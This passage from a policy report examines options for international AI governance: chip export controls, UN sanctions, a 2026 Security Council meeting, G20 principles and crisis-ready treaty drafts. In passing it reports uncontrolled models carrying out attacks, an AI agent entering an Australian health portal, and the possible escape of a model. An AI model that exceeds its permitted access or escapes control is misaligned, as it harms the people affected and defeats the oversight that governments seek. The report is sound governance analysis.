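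Fear of retaliation may restrain governments more than trade law does. The WTO's Appellate Body has lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a dispute can appeal and leave the case unresolved. In August 2025 President Trump threatened countries that tax or regulate American technology companies with tariffs and restrictions on chip exports. A coalition that excluded an American developer could therefore lose access to the chips its own companies need.

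### Denying chips

Export controls limit what AI developers can buy instead of what they can sell. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and its rules also cover some chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The Dutch government has never licensed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China. The controls need only a few governments to cooperate because some steps in the supply chain depend on very few companies.

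Export controls harm the country that enforces them. In 2025 Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after Washington restricted exports of a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. China can also retaliate through its control of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. It announced broad export restrictions on these metals in October 2025, then suspended the restrictions under a truce with Washington. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, now cites restrictions by both countries as a reason for Europe to invest in its own technology, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

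Today's chip export controls don't deter Chinese companies from crossing a red line, because the controls apply to China however safely its developers behave. A company that complies with a safety rule faces the same penalty as one that breaks it. To turn the controls into a sanction, Washington would have to sell chips to developers who kept an agreement and cut off those who did not. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a more advanced chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. This shows that the controls can be bargained over, though in this case he asked for money instead of safety.

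Other countries can't put the same pressure on the United States. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that American developers use, and the Netherlands could stop selling and servicing ASML's chipmaking machines. But both rely on American protection and customers, and a halt in supply would damage every country that buys chips.

### Referral to the Security Council

The Security Council can order all UN members to impose sanctions, a power no other international body has. Its decisions need nine votes out of 15, and any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them. A resolution against a developer that either government backed would therefore fail.

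The Council has been more useful against states without a veto. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions ten months later and added several more rounds by 2010. The sanctions restricted arms, nuclear trade and finance, and together with American and European measures they helped bring Iran to the 2015 agreement that limited its nuclear programme.

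The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a way round the veto, known as the snapback. If a party complained of serious violations, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the UN Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in August 2025 and the sanctions returned the next month, but Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. The snapback stopped a veto from blocking the sanctions, but it could not make other governments enforce them.

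North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, and the IAEA reported the country to the UN Security Council the next month. The Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Council then tightened them repeatedly until 2017, with the support of China and Russia, but North Korea kept building weapons. Russia and China vetoed further sanctions in 2022. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that reported on violations, though the sanctions remain in force.

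The UN Security Council could plausibly act against a dangerous AI project in a third country that neither the United States nor China protected. An AI treaty could borrow the snapback, in which penalties start automatically unless members vote to stop them, but the United States and China would have to accept this before either had broken a rule. Between those two countries, the main penalty for breaking a limit would still be that the other stops keeping to its own, as in a repeated game.

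## Why governments disagree about a global AI authority

Any strong penalty against a frontier developer needs the consent of its host government, usually the United States or China. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, both governments explained what they were willing to accept.

### The Security Council meeting

The Council had discussed the risks of AI in 2023 and 2024. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired this meeting. According to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*, a European diplomat told Reuters that its main purpose was to show how a loss of control over AI could affect international security, and whether interacting algorithms could one day start a war.

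Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, argued against a global authority. He listed steps Washington already takes, including testing new models with their developers, coordinating repairs to security flaws and clarifying how existing law applies to harmful uses (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*), and concluded that the United States had no reason to pause development or accept new global structures. He wanted each country to legislate for its own people, and he accepted international dialogue as long as it did not "drift towards global governance" (News' *‘US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’*, 2026).

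President Trump had rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI the day before, but his main argument was about competition with China. He told the General Assembly that the United States led China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle the technology's growth. At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He estimated the American lead at a year or more and did not want to share the technology, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

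A treaty that the US Senate approved could satisfy the concern about self-government. But if the concern is keeping the US lead over China, Washington would reject any limit that let China catch up, whoever approved it.

In June the US administration temporarily halted two Anthropic models for safety reasons, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues and described talks with allies about particular security threats (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026)). So Washington seems to object less to government control of AI than to giving foreign governments a share of that control.

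China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Xi told Trump the next day that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. But China has not offered to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) judge in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, that Beijing cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Chinese state media have also accused the United States of using safety as a means of control, and criticised Anthropic for not giving China its most powerful models.

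Barrot wanted an international framework to regulate AI. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, argued that governments could not leave public safety to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

The Council also heard from one scientist and three company heads:

- **Yoshua Bengio**, who co-chairs the UN scientific panel, named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He considered them too global for any country to contain alone, and asked for agreements that promote AI that is safe by design.
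- **Sam Altman** of OpenAI argued that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe. He said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.
- **Dario Amodei** of Anthropic asked for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models and check each other's promises.
- **Clément Delangue** of Hugging Face was most worried about unequal access to powerful AI, between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and the rest. He proposed more open-source AI, and a duty to share the full record of what an AI agent did in an incident.

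Delangue's and Amodei's remedies partly conflict. Inspectors can check a model more easily if they know who runs it, and nobody can recall an open model after its release. Each remedy also suits its proposer's business, since Delangue's Hugging Face hosts open models and Amodei's Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

| Proposal | Who supported it at the meeting | American position |
|---|---|---|
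| Reporting of AI incidents | Bengio, Altman, Amodei, Delangue | Agreed to a channel with China |
| Common standards for testing models | Altman, Amodei | Prefers sharing best practice |
| Checks on states' promises | Amodei | No public support |
| An international regulatory framework | France; China called for stronger frameworks | Rejects it |

Incident reporting, which requires governments to give up the least, has the widest support. In press accounts of the meeting, none of these speakers asked for a body that could punish a developer.

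### The objections and how well they hold up

Kratsios told the Council that governments would be regulating something they do not understand. Jensen Huang of Nvidia made a similar point at a G20 meeting of technology ministers three weeks earlier, urging governments to regulate actual harm, not hypothetical harm. At the same meeting, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, pointed out that uncontrolled models had already carried out attacks.

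David Collingridge described the underlying dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, governments can still change how it develops but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, changing it has become difficult. This dilemma is a good reason to be careful with fixed numerical limits, because a limit on training compute constrains AI capabilities less each year as developers become more efficient. But it is not a reason to avoid incident reports and shared tests, which would give governments some of the understanding they lack.

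Some governments object that a global AI authority would take away their sovereignty, though a treaty binds only states that consent to it. The United States has already consented to international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but a law Congress passed in 1998 allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. An AI treaty would probably need a similar clause, and China would then demand one too.

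Leaving regulation to each country mainly protects the sovereignty of countries that have AI developers. When an OpenAI agent entered an Australian health portal in June, Australia's parliament had no say over how the company tested its agents. Kratsios argued in New Delhi in February that real sovereignty means owning and using the best technology, which he said America wanted to help such countries get (Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*). Accepting that help would give them better tools but make them more dependent on suppliers they cannot inspect.

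Whether a global AI authority would make the leading country give up its advantage depends on the rule it enforces. Suppose American developers are 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, the low end of Trump's estimate.

| Rule | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nobody may go beyond a fixed level of capability | None, once Chinese developers reach the same level a year later |
| Every developer waits three months for tests before each release | 12 months |
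| Only American developers wait | 9 months |

Trump is right that the United States would lose its lead under a permanent ceiling, as it would under rules that bound only American companies. Equal delays in both countries would preserve the lead, but American officials would have to believe that Chinese laboratories were waiting too, which requires access that Beijing resists. Some supporters of a ceiling would reply that a lead is worth little if nobody can control the most capable models.

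**One authority would hold too much power.** In New Delhi Kratsios warned against "centralised control", while Bengio fears that power will become concentrated without international rules. An agency that only tests models and reports results does not control the technology, but a single world laboratory, such as the Multinational AGI Consortium Miotti proposes, would give great power to whoever controlled it. Nuclear safeguards split inspection, judgement and sanctions between different bodies, which makes abuse harder but also slows enforcement.

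**International rules take too long.** Talks on autonomous weapons have lasted 13 years without a binding result. But a treaty can speed up later changes. Under the Montreal Protocol, members can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and developing members. The change then binds every member without new ratification. So far they have always reached consensus, but the possibility of a vote makes it harder for one country to block a change. Members of an AI treaty could adjust its testing thresholds every year in the same way. Negotiating the original treaty would still take time, and a government that expected to lose votes might refuse to join.

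**Large companies or states would capture it.** Three of the four people who briefed the Council run AI companies. Large developers can afford common tests more easily than start-ups can, so they might welcome rules that hold back smaller rivals. Wilkinson and colleagues report that the digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50 percent more than four years earlier.

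But companies already have this influence without an international authority. Elon Musk, Huang and Altman all attended the G20 technology meeting hosted by the Trump administration and supported its light approach to regulation. Altman also spoke there about the need for international standards.

Capture by powerful states is harder to prevent. An agency would depend more on the United States and China than they would on it, so both could demand a veto or an exemption as a condition of joining. This is probably the most serious objection, along with the loss of the American lead, because careful drafting cannot remove it.

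### Who speaks for everyone else

The former OECD chief of staff who wrote in IPS Journal also complained that, apart from member states' representatives, no woman and nobody from civil society or the Global South spoke. She suggested that the Council could have invited the journalist Maria Ressa, the scientific panel's other co-chair. She also objected that a body responsible for peace and security left out discrimination, job losses and the effects of AI on young people.

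Many of the Council's members did not want its work to interfere with that of other UN agencies. An AI authority would be easier to create with a narrow mandate, but governments without frontier developers would have less reason to support it. Widening the mandate would attract more supporters but also cause more disputes over who is responsible for what.

Developing countries complain about access as much as representation. In the declaration from the New Delhi summit, governments said AI resources should not remain concentrated in a few advanced economies (Business Standard, *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*, 2026). António Guterres had warned at the summit against leaving AI's future to a handful of countries or "a few billionaires". Wilkinson and colleagues find that many governments in the Global South care more about getting computing power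 and data than about writing their own rules.

These governments have reason to distrust a ceiling on AI development. India called the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory because it let only five countries keep nuclear weapons, and India has never joined. The treaty also promised cooperation on civilian nuclear energy, which gave other countries a reason to accept the unequal terms. An AI agreement that preserved the gap between the leaders and everyone else would need to offer a similar benefit.

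Civil society groups are often concerned about different harms. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), staff of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, cite a 2021 UN report that recommended banning AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. Such a ban would cover surveillance systems far less capable than frontier models, and an agency that tested only the most powerful models would never examine them.

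### A UN treaty and the choice of a secretary-general

A UN treaty would give all 193 members a say, and it could use the existing scientific panel and Global Dialogue. But a majority can write a treaty without being able to make powerful states join it. In 2017, 122 governments voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It entered into force in 2021, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined. Consensus can instead produce weak terms. Wilkinson and colleagues criticise the World Health Organization's recent Pandemic Agreement because its guidance on essential matters, such as fair access to vaccines, is either missing or not binding.

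The UN also doesn't know who will lead it in January. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. The Security Council recommends a successor, who needs at least nine votes and no veto, and the General Assembly makes the appointment (allAfrica's *Liberia Seeks Breakthrough On Next UN Secretary General*). The tenth informal poll, on 30 November, did not produce a winner. Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears* gave the results for four of the eight candidates:

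| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, UN trade chief, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, diplomat, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, UN ambassador, Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, has suggested that the Council may need to consider a caretaker. A caretaker could keep the existing AI bodies running but would have little authority to push reluctant governments to adopt a treaty. Hickok and colleagues want the next secretary-general to build on Guterres's AI initiatives, several of which he announced only in July.

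### The G20, from Miami to Manchester

The G20 brings together the United States, China, the European Union and India without needing a treaty, but its members have just moved away from an AI authority. At the technology ministers' meeting in North Carolina on 2 September, all G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed the Carolina Principles, an American text. They agreed to regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it, and consider the downsides of delaying useful products, according to Eastland in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*.

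The principles are not binding, and the advice against new bodies seems to concern each member's own regulators. But a White House official had announced beforehand that Washington would press members not to set up AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Opponents of an international agency can now cite a text that Britain, France and China all supported. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's position with Xi's, which is accurate for their speeches, but the contrast is less clear in the documents their governments endorse.

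G20 leaders are due to adopt the principles formally in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The summit is unlikely to produce an AI institution, since Washington has cut the agenda and not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Britain then takes over the presidency and plans to hold a summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to HuffPost's *Χωρίς ΔΝΤ και Παγκόσμια Τράπεζα η σύνοδος κορυφής των G20*. An official familiar with the British plans listed debt, financial reform, private investment and development banks as likely priorities, but not AI, despite Miliband's promise.

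Britain has a good precedent for creating an international body without a treaty. The G20 summit it hosted in London in April 2009 created the Financial Stability Board. The leaders built the board from an existing forum and brought in large emerging economies, including China. But they acted during a banking crisis that had hurt nearly all of their countries.

A G20 chair can also go ahead without Washington. In November 2025, South Africa's summit adopted a declaration that the other members had drafted without the United States, which boycotted the meeting. A White House official called this "shameful", according to Dawn's *G20 nations adopt declaration without US input*. Britain could get a declaration on AI in the same way, but the declaration would not give testers access to American laboratories.

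The G7 is small and founded the Financial Action Task Force, so it could start an AI body quickly. But it excludes China, and the United States will chair it in 2027 under the usual rotation.

### A coalition without Washington and Beijing

The 32 states that have signed the Norwegian and Finnish call could set up their own body, which neither the United States nor China could veto. They could share testers and incident reports, and agree on common conditions for entering their markets.

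The IPS Journal article cites the International Energy Agency as an example of how fast governments can act. Arab oil producers cut supplies in October 1973, and 16 oil-importing countries founded the agency in November 1974. Members had to hold emergency stocks of oil and share supplies if a shortage reached 7 percent. Oil producers stayed outside, as AI producers might. France also refused to join until 1992.

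The example of the International Energy Agency supports the idea that countries can organise without the suppliers they depend on. But the United States led the agency's founding, and its members had oil to share when supplies ran short. An AI coalition would have no stock of frontier models to draw on if American companies withdrew theirs.

Many governments might therefore hesitate to join. Wilkinson and colleagues describe middle powers as anxious about their access to frontier technology, which has made them less willing to support strict rules. The United States is offering these countries American AI, and it has reportedly considered making some of them choose between its partnerships and China's World AI Cooperation Organization. A coalition would be safer for its members if it started with something the United States does not object to, such as sharing incident reports, and set conditions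 for American companies later.

### A deal between the United States and China first

The United States and China could reach an agreement first, and other countries could join later. The agreement would cover most frontier developers from the start, and neither country would fear being bound alone. In 1967 Washington and Moscow submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that set its basic terms, and other states then negotiated changes, including a stronger commitment by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

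In a more recent example, from climate policy, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced their countries' plans to limit emissions in November 2014, and nearly every government adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015. The United States has since left that agreement twice, so a deal between two leaders may not last after one of them leaves office.

So far the United States and China have agreed only on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue. Trump has ruled out slowing down and shows no interest in exchanging technology, but an incident channel doesn't require either side to share its models. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability last. The next chance to extend the arrangement is at the G20 summit in Miami, where Trump expects to meet Xi, according to AiF's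 *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). In July, sources described the G20 summit to Patrick (2026) as a backdrop for that meeting, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*.

### Texts prepared for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think a binding agreement is nearly impossible under present conditions. They expect that a crisis could briefly weaken resistance to rules, and they want governments to have draft agreements ready in case that happens.

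Each draft would have a fixed core that sets out its scope and main duties. Governments would add modules to suit the crisis, such as rules for a particular sector. Crossing an agreed red line would trigger emergency steps, and national AI institutes would have formal duties in a crisis. Governments could discuss the drafts informally at the UN's Global Dialogue.

The main precedent for this method is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added a family of refrigerant gases to the Montreal Protocol. The United States had supported a full draft for years before enough governments agreed. No disaster prompted that agreement, so it is evidence for drafting early but not for waiting until a crisis.

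Chernobyl is a better fit, because soft law and a crisis both contributed to a binding convention. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on reporting radioactive releases in 1985, and negotiators could build on them when they wrote the convention in 1986.

To explain why some crises lead to lasting rules, Wilkinson and colleagues compare three others:

| Crisis | Result | Their explanation |
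|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules for banks | All major powers suffered, and institutions already existed |
| WannaCry, a 2017 cyberattack that disrupted British hospitals | National reforms, but few international ones | Technical experts had authority at home, but no international body had jurisdiction |
| Covid-19 | Little durable international machinery | Governments disputed its origin and blamed each other, and the World Health Organization was weak |

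Three cases cannot prove the explanation, and the researchers chose them partly for their differences. But the explanation fits the AI incidents of summer 2026, which happened after the paper appeared. The harm was limited, the known attacks came from American companies' models, and no international body had jurisdiction. Governments responded with the Norwegian and Finnish call, the Paris Declaration and a US-China channel, but no binding rules.

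Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest postponing the questions on which governments disagree most, including enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty, until governments approve the final text. Negotiators would then face these questions in the middle of an emergency. They could reduce this problem by writing two or three versions of each disputed clause in advance, so that leaders would only have to choose.

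The type of crisis also matters. A market crash caused by AI trading systems would probably hurt every major economy, and finance ministries already have a forum in the Financial Stability Board. After the release of an engineered pathogen or the escape of a model, Washington and Beijing could each blame the other, as they did over Covid-19. This route is therefore poorly suited to the disasters that Bengio and Amodei fear most. It would help to prepare a procedure for tracing an AI incident to its source, using laboratories that both governments have accepted beforehand, because either government might reject the other's evidence after a disaster.
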